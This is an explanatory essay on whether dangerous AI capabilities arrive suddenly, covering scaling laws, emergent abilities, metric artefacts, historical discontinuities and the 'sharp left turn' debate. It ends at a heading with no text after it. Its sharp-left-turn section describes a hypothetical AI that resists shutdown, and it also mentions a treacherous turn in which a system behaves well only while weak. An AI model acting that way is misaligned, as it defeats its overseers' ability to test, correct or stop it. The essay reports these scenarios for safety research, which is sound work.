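# Whether dangerous AI capabilities arrive suddenly, and how they can be studied in advance

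## What it means for a capability to arrive suddenly

In AI safety research, a capability is something an AI system can do when people prompt it competently and give it suitable tools. Most capabilities are not dangerous, but a few, such as carrying out a long plan independently or breaking into well-defended computer networks, could make a catastrophe possible if a system became good enough at them. The level at which that happens is the capability's danger threshold. Some researchers expect systems to reach such thresholds in a jump, with little or no warning, while others expect them to develop weaker forms of the capability first, which people can observe.

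The disagreement affects whether researchers can study dangerous capabilities in advance. If the first system able to plan and carry out something catastrophic differs sharply from its predecessor, there will be no weaker version of that ability to study. Safety methods that worked on the predecessor would remain untested against the ability until a system already had it. If the ability instead develops through clumsy, half-working stages, researchers can see how those stages fail and try countermeasures on them. The main case is planning and acting over long periods, because an AI system would almost certainly need many steps to cause a catastrophe by itself.

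"Sudden" is a slippery word here, though, and people who argue over it often have different graphs in mind.

### Smooth averages, uneven parts

The usual graph has scale on its horizontal axis. Scale is the size of a training effort, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of data, or the amount of computation (counted in arithmetic operations). A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss is a penalty that is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next.

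Loss turns out to be remarkably regular. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that a model's loss on test text falls along a power law as parameters, data or computation grow, provided the other two do not hold it back. For computation C the law has the form

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation gets below, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the returns come. In language models α is small. With α at 0.05, to take an illustrative value, ten times the computation removes only about 11% of the loss above the floor. The law has no proof behind it, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls it a local empirical model whose slope differs between experimental regimes. But the pattern holds over many orders of magnitude, and developers plan very expensive training runs around it.

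Performance on a particular task is harder to predict than the loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the smooth loss curve with abrupt improvements on some tasks. Every version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. The paper compares this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. One task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely changes.

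In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for how both patterns can hold at once. On their account, a model learns in discrete units, each of which may arrive abruptly. Some units come up in the data far more often than others, so the model learns them at different times, and the sum of many small jumps looks like a smooth decline in loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining the internal workings of models, concludes that most such transitions are too small to show up in total loss, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence that no ability arrived suddenly. Detecting a sudden change in a particular ability requires testing that ability repeatedly while the model trains.

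### The 2022 definition

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an emergent ability, such as addition, as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance. They called this a phase transition, a term from physics for a dramatic change in overall behaviour that an observer of smaller systems would not have foreseen.

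One of Wei and colleagues' examples is a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The score of LaMDA, a Google model, rose sharply only at 68 billion. The scale at which an ability appears therefore varies between models, as Wei and colleagues said explicitly. They counted 14 tasks on which PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters while GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion did not. They thought the most likely explanations were better data and changes in architecture.

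They also gave an example of experts misreading a flat performance curve. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a different design. Google then trained PaLM without the major changes they had suggested, and at 540 billion parameters it beat chance, so more scale had been enough.

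The definition is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it almost unchanged, but cautions that other researchers attribute the suddenness to the choice of score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that the definition describes the shape of a graph, ignores the mechanism, and leaves the false impression that only unpredictable abilities count as emergent. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell point out that emergence in complexity science requires no abrupt change. Describing a liquid by bulk properties such as pressure, without tracking individual molecules, is an example of emergence in this sense. They have a point about the word, but the 2022 sense is the useful one for the question of advance warning, as long as one remembers that it combines two claims, that the ability is missing below a certain scale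 and that extrapolation did not predict it.

### Four ways to be sudden

Wei and colleagues plotted the performance of different models against their scale. Scale is one of at least four axes along which a change can be abrupt, and an ability can improve suddenly along one axis but gradually along another.

Training steps within a single run are the finest-grained of the four. Training makes many thousands of small updates to a model, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the model's starting values. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used checkpoints and seeds to study how abilities appear in Pythia, a family of small open models. They had ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters,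 and 154 checkpoints per run. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence it had seen once in its input. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned to do this, though at different points in training. At smaller sizes, some runs never did. In the run whose probabilities they plotted, the model gave the right token almost no probability up to one checkpoint and a high probability by the next.

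This variation appears among runs that look similar overall. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

The 2022 graphs use model size as their axis, which can mislead because results at a given size also depend on the random seed used in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds at each size on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. As models grew, the share of runs that succeeded mostly rose gradually. Yet when the researchers followed a single seed across sizes, one seed gave a curve with a sudden jump and another gave a nearly straight line. Scaling graphs usually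 show one run per size, so a jump on such a graph may be partly due to chance. The study used toy models and some partly re-initialised language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, because hundreds of runs at the frontier would be too expensive. But a developer training one very large model also sees only one outcome, and cannot tell from it how likely that outcome was.

Governments and the public experience AI progress in calendar time, mostly through releases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes raising an alarm when a company's latest frontier model improves on the previous one at five or more times a baseline rate. The rate is the gain in capability divided by the time between the two models. If they are less than three months apart, the comparison uses an earlier model that is at least three months older than the latest. Progress over calendar time can also jump without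 a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once people prompted the same models to work step by step.

The last axis is effects in the world, which can change abruptly even when the underlying ability improves smoothly. Wei and colleagues noted that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 and PaLM overtook specialised systems on several benchmarks while following smooth, predictable curves. This shifted the field's idea of how to build a language system. Danger could work the same way, with ability rising steadily until it reaches a level at which an attack that used to fail starts to succeed.

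### Discontinuous, fast, unpredicted

A discontinuous change skips intermediate states, while a fast change passes through them quickly. The two look the same on a graph with only a few widely spaced points, as early scaling graphs had. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, observe that plotting five models spread over many orders of magnitude can make a steep but smooth curve look like a sudden jump. For example, the GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between those two sizes. When Ruan and colleagues plotted dozens of models from many families, performance on several tasks from the 2022 list followed an S-shaped curve, with points all along the rise.

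True gaps may still exist. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, highly successful runs first appeared when the network reached three layers, and a network can't have a fractional number of layers. Every series of models is also discontinuous in a trivial sense, because developers train a finite number of them. For safety, the gap between neighbouring models needs to be small enough that lessons from one still apply to the next.

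Whether a change is sudden is separate from whether anyone predicted it. A solar eclipse is sudden, but astronomers can give its time centuries ahead. On a more modest scale, Ruan and colleagues used only weaker models to forecast roughly where several steep curves would turn upward. A slow change can also surprise everyone if nobody measures it. The distinction matters because a forecast gives people time to prepare, while an intermediate state gives them something to run experiments on. A laboratory that knew when a capability would arrive but had no weaker version to study would still have to design its defences without those experiments.

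### A four-month climb between six-monthly releases

Suppose a system's success rate at some dangerous task climbs steadily from 10% to 90% over four months, and its developer releases a model every six months. If one release comes a month before the climb begins, the next comes a month after it ends. Outsiders would see the rate go from 10% to 90% between releases and reasonably call it a jump. The change would be sudden for them, even though the capability improved gradually. A developer who tested a checkpoint every month during the climb would have seen about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

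If the climb is equally likely to start at any point in the six-month release cycle, releases miss it entirely one time in three, because it fits between two releases only when it starts in the first two months after one of them. Otherwise, a release lands somewhere on the slope, possibly near the top. More frequent testing can guarantee some notice. When a climb lasts d months and tests come every s months, the first test on the slope comes at least d − s months before the top. For this four-month climb, monthly tests give at least three months of notice, while six-monthly tests guarantee none. If the danger threshold is 50% rather than 90%, the climb to it takes two months, and monthly tests guarantee only one month of notice.

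The reason to test models on a fixed schedule is that capabilities may arrive suddenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, criticises a policy that commits to a new risk assessment when a model shows "meaningful new capabilities", because by the time anyone notices the new capabilities, they may exceed what the developer's safeguards can handle.

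The example is generous in assuming a slope that lasts for months. In the Pythia runs, an ability could go from almost nothing to success between two checkpoints, even though most checkpoints were only 1,000 steps apart, about 0.7% of the whole run. The same fraction of a three-month training run is about fifteen hours. But those models were tiny and the tasks were narrow, and an ability with many parts, as long-horizon planning presumably is, may well behave differently.

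People disagree about whether dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, and about several related questions. Do models acquire abilities abruptly during training, and if so, does anything measurable change inside them first? Can anyone predict from weaker models when a stronger one will cross a threshold? If a system becomes slightly more reliable at single steps, how much longer are the tasks it can finish? Could planning develop in a model's internal states without showing in the text it writes? How much warning have tests of frontier systems given over the past few years? The hardest question may be whether studying a weak form of a dangerous ability teaches us anything that remains true of the strong form.

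## The case that a gradual change lies beneath apparent jumps

People who expect dangerous capabilities to arrive gradually accept that test scores jump, but they think the jump usually comes from how the tests are scored. In their view, a model gets a little better at each part of a task as it grows, but the score doesn't change until the improvement is large enough. If they are right, researchers with a finer measure could watch a capability develop before the model can complete the task.

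*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) contributed the algebra and the best-known experiments supporting this view. The history of technology also supports it, since very large jumps are fairly rare and a few of them had steady underlying trends.

### How steady progress produces a sudden score

Suppose the right answer to a question is k tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then p^k. Many benchmarks score by exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so the model's expected score is also p^k. The table shows this score for ten-token answers. Its third column is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which rises towards zero as that probability approaches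 1.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Log-likelihood of the right answer | Chance that all ten are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | −2.2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 90% |

Increasing p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three errors per answer and raises the exact-match score by 11 points. Increasing it from 0.8 to 0.99 removes about two more and raises the score by 80 points. Most of the errors disappear before the score moves much, so someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the model learned the task late and fast.

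Small tests make this worse. At p = 0.5, a model gets about one answer in a thousand completely right, so nine times out of ten it would score exactly zero on a test with 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues combined the p^k argument with a scaling law. If the loss per token falls as a power of N, the number of parameters, then

p = exp(−(N/c)^(−α)) and score ≈ exp(−k·(N/c)^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants. The tokens of a real answer are not independent, as they admit, so this is only an approximation. It still copes well with GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. A curve of this form drawn through the scores of the two largest versions (8% and 80%) gives about 0.5% at 6 billion parameters, which fits the near-zero scores of the smaller ones.

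For the score to rise from 8% to 80%, the formula requires the model's loss on the digits of the sums to fall about elevenfold while the model grows about thirteenfold, whatever the length of the answer. Loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly. Exact-match scoring can explain why nobody saw the early progress, but if the formula is roughly right, GPT-3 must also have improved at addition unusually quickly as it grew.

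When scale is plotted on a logarithmic axis, requiring longer answers shifts the whole performance curve towards larger models without making it steeper, so perhaps only the largest model in a given family has reached the part of the curve that rises.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's API, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When scored by exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

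They also wrote many more test questions. On this larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts. This is good evidence because the results could have contradicted the theory. But it covers only two arithmetic tasks, and four models are too few to establish that a curve is smooth.

The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks assembled by hundreds of researchers. If models' abilities do jump, the jump should appear under any reasonable score. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed jumps. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 definition, had labelled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and over 92% of them appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a full mark if the model assigns its highest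 probability to the right option and nothing otherwise.

Multiple choice needs a separate explanation, because the model makes only one choice per question, so p^k doesn't apply. On a question with two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 49% scores zero, while one that gives it 51% gets full marks. If a model is near 50% on many questions at once, a slight improvement raises its total score sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on LaMDA, whose outputs are available through BIG-Bench. When they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

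The 92% may partly reflect how common those two metrics are. On the other hand, BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the jumps mostly failed to show up under the other scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that chance produced some of the reported jumps. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, researchers had a very large number of graphs in which to find one. (They put it at about a million combinations, though their own figures multiply to roughly 90,000.)

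In the third test, they tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported jumps. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. Then they defined a score that counts only the images whose error is below a fixed cut-off. On this score, the networks appeared to gain an ability suddenly as size increased. They got similar results with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

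The vision experiments show that a score can make steady progress look like a jump, but not how many of the language-model jumps came about this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the jumps in earlier papers might well be a mirage, but they explicitly decline to claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### When only the right answer counts

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is often the right thing to measure. A person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but still useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* uses a similar sum to support the opposite intuition. For 100 + 278, 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34.

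An attack on a computer network that fails at its last step does no damage, so an all-or-nothing score measures present danger better than partial credit does. But partial credit may be a good measure of how close the danger is. A defender who wants advance warning needs to know that an attacker now completes nine steps out of ten, up from five last year.

Wei largely agrees that a smooth substitute would be valuable if it let researchers predict the all-or-nothing score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In his 2022 paper, loss improved in small models whose task scores were still at chance, but he and his colleagues could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to tell beforehand which metrics will show a jump, or when, so she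 considers the abilities still unpredictable.

He also disputes that finer scores always remove the jump. On a task that asks for English text in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself departs sharply from its earlier trend. On other BIG-Bench tasks, several scores that give partial credit all rise sharply at the same scale. On some tasks, models get worse over several sizes and then improve sharply, and he doubts that any change of metric would make that look smooth.

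The best-known experiment on this side is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues. They plotted performance against a model's training loss instead of its size, and tested intermediate checkpoints on two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. They scored each checkpoint by accuracy, by the probability it gave to the right option, and by the Brier score. On all three measures, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and then improved.

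The Brier score did improve a little before that point, but this may not be the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues predict. A model can improve its Brier score by spreading its probability more evenly across the options, without getting better at identifying the correct one. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75.

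Du and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics cannot remove the tipping point. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, they propose to redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher training loss lack and models with lower loss have. Their conclusion counts against the hope that partial credit would always give early warning. It counts less against the broader idea of gradual change, because a tipping point marks where improvement starts, not how fast it continues. Developers also track loss continuously, so if the tipping point were fixed, they would at least know at what loss to look for the ability.

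However, the tipping point may move. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. It also cites experiments in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities when the test material differed from the training material.

### Likelihood as an early signal

Some evidence for hidden progress predates the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. The BIG-Bench team had picked out seven tasks on which accuracy turned sharply upward at some model size. The log-likelihood of the right answers on those tasks rose smoothly, even across the sizes at which accuracy was flat.

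In 2022 some AI safety researchers thought these curves might give early warning of worrying behaviour in future models, such as seeking power or deceiving users. Researchers could write hundreds of multiple-choice questions in which one option is the worrying behaviour, and track the log-likelihood that small to large models assign to that option. A rising trend would be evidence that the behaviour is coming, perhaps well before any model displays it in the text it writes. Researchers might even be able to test countermeasures at that stage by checking whether they change the trend.

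Under this proposal, the direction of the trend may indicate whether a behaviour is coming, but not when. The p^k table shows why, since a model with p = 0.8 gets most two-token answers right (64%) but most ten-token answers wrong. To predict when accuracy will rise, a forecaster also needs to know what counts as success, how long the outputs are, and how much the model's preference for the right answer varies from question to question. Defenders of the proposal thought a forecaster could estimate all of this from small models, and suggested testing that claim by withholding the large models' results.

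Critics had several objections, the most basic being that the curves came from tasks on which accuracy had already jumped. If tasks that never jump have equally smooth curves, a smooth rise does not help predict which abilities are about to appear. An online discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, includes a mock dialogue with a similar point. One speaker can extend the line for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as far as anyone likes, but has no idea at what size models will start to learn from a few examples or which ability will come next.

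In a 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues plotted the average log-likelihoods of the right and wrong options on multiple-choice questions. Both rose slowly together until training computation passed about 10^22 operations, and then separated. Wei and colleagues explained that larger models give fewer extreme probabilities, which raises the average for every option. So for most of the range, the right answer's rising likelihood did not mean that the models were getting better at choosing it.

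The same could easily happen with dangerous behaviour. A larger model writes more coherent text, so it gives a higher probability to almost any coherent sentence, including a sinister one. Tracking the gap between the sinister option and comparable harmless ones removes this false alarm, but also much of the early warning, because in the 2022 figure the corresponding gap did not appear until the models started to succeed.

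A flat curve can also mislead, since it may mean only that the question is badly put. On a BIG-Bench task called Web of Lies, PaLM's accuracy stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, at every model size until testers prompted it to reason step by step. With that prompt, accuracy rose with size from about 45% to nearly 100%. Some behaviour may also be so far beyond a weak system that its likelihood is practically zero and shows no trend, like a chimpanzee's chance of inventing algebra.

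Critics also pointed out that a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt changes inside a model. The defenders reasonably replied that overall loss hides such changes by averaging over a lot of other text, whereas the BIG-Bench curves for accuracy and log-likelihood came from the same questions. One underlying improvement therefore plausibly drove both curves.

They also expected complex behaviour such as deception to develop more smoothly than performance on any single benchmark task, because it draws on many abilities, and many small steps combined tend to look smooth. This is plausible for both deception and long-horizon planning, but it was a guess when they made it, and the BIG-Bench curves do not test it.

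### Jumps in older technologies

The historical argument depends on how often technologies of any kind have leapt ahead of their trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined this in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept updating until 2020. The researchers looked for likely examples of sudden progress, chose a measure for each, such as the span of the longest bridge, and collected historical data. They extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years early each new record came.

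Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. At that rate, reaching 800 would have taken a hundred years, so a new record of 800 today is 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump large if it equaled at least a century of progress at the old rate, and robust if the researchers judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 12 of 38 trends had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Ten events accounted for all of these jumps, which supplied on average about 14% of all the progress in a trend. The researchers deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so a third is a loose upper limit on the share of technology trends with such jumps. Katja Grace concluded that these jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

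Jumps were also concentrated in less important measures. Trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. The six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product serves its purpose had no large jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggests that this may be because a new invention usually replaces something slightly worse that people already use widely. If advanced AI had an economically important new power, earlier and clumsier ways of getting the same result would probably have left a trend already. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI will be an exception, though it regards the question as open.

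The counts depend on judgement, much as benchmark scores do. The steamship Great Eastern of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came about 400 years early if ship sizes were expected to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early against the steeper, hyperbolic curve that warships had been following.

Measuring jumps in years of past progress also suits AI safety poorly. The study included two trends in AI, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of programs that label images, and found no jump of ten years or more in either. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image labelling in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts does not count it as a discontinuity. A model that arrived a few years ahead of trend today would not count either, but it would leave safety researchers very little time to prepare.

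Individual cases may be the most useful part of the history, because they show how steady progress can end in a jump. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further every year since 1903, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing that year, they went about four times as fast as the best liner.

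Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start out at around 7,000 knots to cross an ocean. The first one to get across was therefore bound to be much faster than any aeroplane. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this. In both cases, a person would have had years of warning from watching the right component, but none from watching only the record for ocean crossings.

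Nuclear weapons fit the gradual view less well. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. Grace lists several possible contributing factors, including newly discovered physics, a sudden and enormous budget, and the fact that a nuclear chain reaction dies out without a critical mass of material.

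## The case for expecting thresholds with little warning

People who expect dangerous capabilities to arrive with little warning often compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that a reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if it produces slightly more. After a thousand rounds, an average of 0.99 leaves about 0.004% of the original number of neutrons, while an average of 1.01 leaves about 21,000 times the original number. Adding a little uranium moves the average smoothly past one, and the physics is the same on both sides of that threshold.

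People use comparisons like this to support two claims, often without distinguishing them. One is that general intelligence has a real threshold, past which a system can suddenly do far more than its predecessors could. The other is that AI systems may improve steadily and still have sudden effects, because those effects depend on whether the systems can beat something fixed, such as human defences. Where researchers would need to look for warnings depends on which claim is true.

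### The sharp left turn

The best-known prediction of a real threshold is the "sharp left turn", from Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects one team's AI to start working well, at some point, in situations far beyond its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world largely on its own. It probably wouldn't need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without natural selection for rocket engineering.

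Soares expects alignment, meaning that the system pursues the goals its developers intended, to fail at the same moment. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning usefully, so systems tend to converge on them, but that nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards those of its developers. He imagines a company that concludes alignment is easy because it has trained its AI to accept being removed from various games and to answer moral questions correctly. After the turn, the system reasons much better, notices that it can't achieve much once it is switched off, and starts to resist shutdown. The company's earlier tests accurately described the system only as it was before the turn.

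A sharp left turn is a change in what an AI system can do. It differs from a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win. It also doesn't require an AI that keeps redesigning itself, though Soares thinks that is one way it could happen. Humans, for example, far outdo other animals even though they can't redesign their own brains.

The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares says that people have already seen most of the early evidence he expects, and admits that this is inconvenient. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Watching AI systems pass certain capability levels without a sharp left turn might also change it, but he can't say beforehand which levels.

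### Chimpanzees, humans and the last component

The main evidence for a threshold is human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and ours has no extra module for engineering. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the main anatomical difference is size, with the human brain three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans built rockets. Soares notes that human machines fly much faster and higher than other animals do, and carry much heavier cargo.

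If AI works the same way, tracking log-likelihoods could fail completely. A chimpanzee's chance of inventing algebra was negligible, and measuring it would have given no warning that a species able to do so would evolve soon, in evolutionary terms. A better-informed observer might have measured tool use, or how much young apes learn by watching their elders, but would have needed to know that these abilities mattered.

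Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that human success may have depended on several abilities, each of which had to be good enough before the combination worked. The others would achieve little until the last one arrived, and then all of them would become useful at once. In AI, the missing component might be long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after training. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these only as possibilities, and say that nobody knows what the thresholds are or how far away they are.

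A laboratory in this position might see a modest improvement in a system's memory followed by a large jump in all its other abilities. It could get some warning by giving today's systems a crude substitute, such as a well-organised file of notes, for the component it suspects is holding them back, and checking how much their other abilities improve. This works only if someone guesses the right component and can build a substitute for it.

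The comparison with brain size also needs care, because it doesn't show where a threshold would lie, if there is one. According to the supplement, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion about four years later. That equals five or six successive increases, each as large proportionally as the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's. They can't all have had the effect that brain growth had on our ancestors.

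The threshold may not be very sharp. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI risk, argued in a discussion with Yudkowsky that the human genome sits right at the threshold, which limits how sharp the threshold can be. If it were extremely sharp, ordinary genetic differences should leave some people below it.

AI Impacts objects, more basically, that evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and getting on with each other, and that their descendants' ability to do science was a by-product. Selecting directly for scientific ability could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that did science somewhat badly. AI developers do aim directly at the skills they want, so they are more likely than evolution was to produce weak versions of those skills first.

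### Pope's reply: culture made the difference

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that humans went through a sharp transition but thinks it had a cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die. Only genes pass reliably to the next generation, and they change very slowly. Humans got around this by passing on knowledge through culture.

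Pope estimates that a brain making two learning updates a second would make about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in the culture, culture would move about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, individual brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, and the abrupt change came when their learning began to accumulate.

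AI training, by contrast, has no 100,000-fold speedup available. Developers already put most of their computation into training one large model, and they don't throw away anything comparable to a lifetime's learning. They do start each new model from scratch, but each uses several times as much computation as the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest one, so even perfect reuse would add little.

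Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly if AI systems take over AI research or gather their own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human transition, and researchers can already experiment with early forms of each.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brains and AI safety, finds this reply incomplete. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he divides cultural progress into producing and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. He says Pope's argument covers only the first. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense, keep those, and correct the rest. In early 2025 Byrnes judged that public AI models could not do this to any significant degree, because what a model worked out in one conversation did not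 become part of its permanent knowledge.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training an AI, but his own argument doesn't depend on it. He argues that a system that could judge ideas in any field and keep building on them would be a new kind of system. He guesses that the transition to it would be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years.

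Pope's explanation of the human jump is plausible enough that the jump alone is weak evidence for a threshold in AI, though a threshold remains possible. The case for one now depends mostly on whether AI systems still lack some component like the one Byrnes describes, and on how quickly the rest of the system would improve once developers added it. Both questions are about particular AI systems, so comparing humans with chimpanzees can't settle them.

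### Steady progress, sudden consequences

In his review of the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill complained that it jumps from current models to strong superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks the period in between is crucial, because people could use each generation of AI to help align the next and would learn what the first superintelligent systems will be like.

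Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He doubts that today's trends will last all the way to superintelligence, because trend lines usually hold for a few years and then give way to new ones. His main point, which applies even if the trends do last, is that a smooth rise in ability need not bring a smooth rise in power. He gives the example of a ruler who tries to prevent a coup by giving his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but one day it is large enough to overthrow the ruler.

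The ruler in this example can count the soldiers, so he has plenty of warning that the general is getting stronger. But he can't learn how the general will behave once a coup could succeed, because every test of the general's loyalty took place when a coup would have failed. The example is therefore a better argument against relying on tests of weak systems than against the possibility of advance warning.

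MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misread him as relaxed about the risk. What he calls gradual progress could still be alarmingly fast. He thinks that once AI fully automates AI research, the field might make three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger acceleration.

The two sides even disagree about whether the book's argument needs a sudden jump in capabilities. Bensinger says the AI in the book's disaster story stalls at around human level, and the supplement says thresholds are not essential to the conclusion that superintelligence would kill everyone. Clara Collier, another critic of the book, says its core premise makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level general AI and earlier systems.

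In 2026 some defenders of the book cited coding agents as one everyday example of steady progress with sudden results. These are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, such agents were somewhat useful, but their errors tended to pile up. By November, with Claude Opus 4.5, enthusiastic users thought they could use agents to automate much of software development. The new model seemed to be an ordinary improvement on the previous one, but it was reliable enough to trust with whole jobs.

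Nine months is quick, but it is long enough for developers to release several models, and programmers had already seen weaker agents fail in recognisable ways. The example is much better evidence that agents became useful suddenly than that they skipped intermediate stages. It also relies heavily on users' impressions, which can change faster than the software does.

### Checking the chess example

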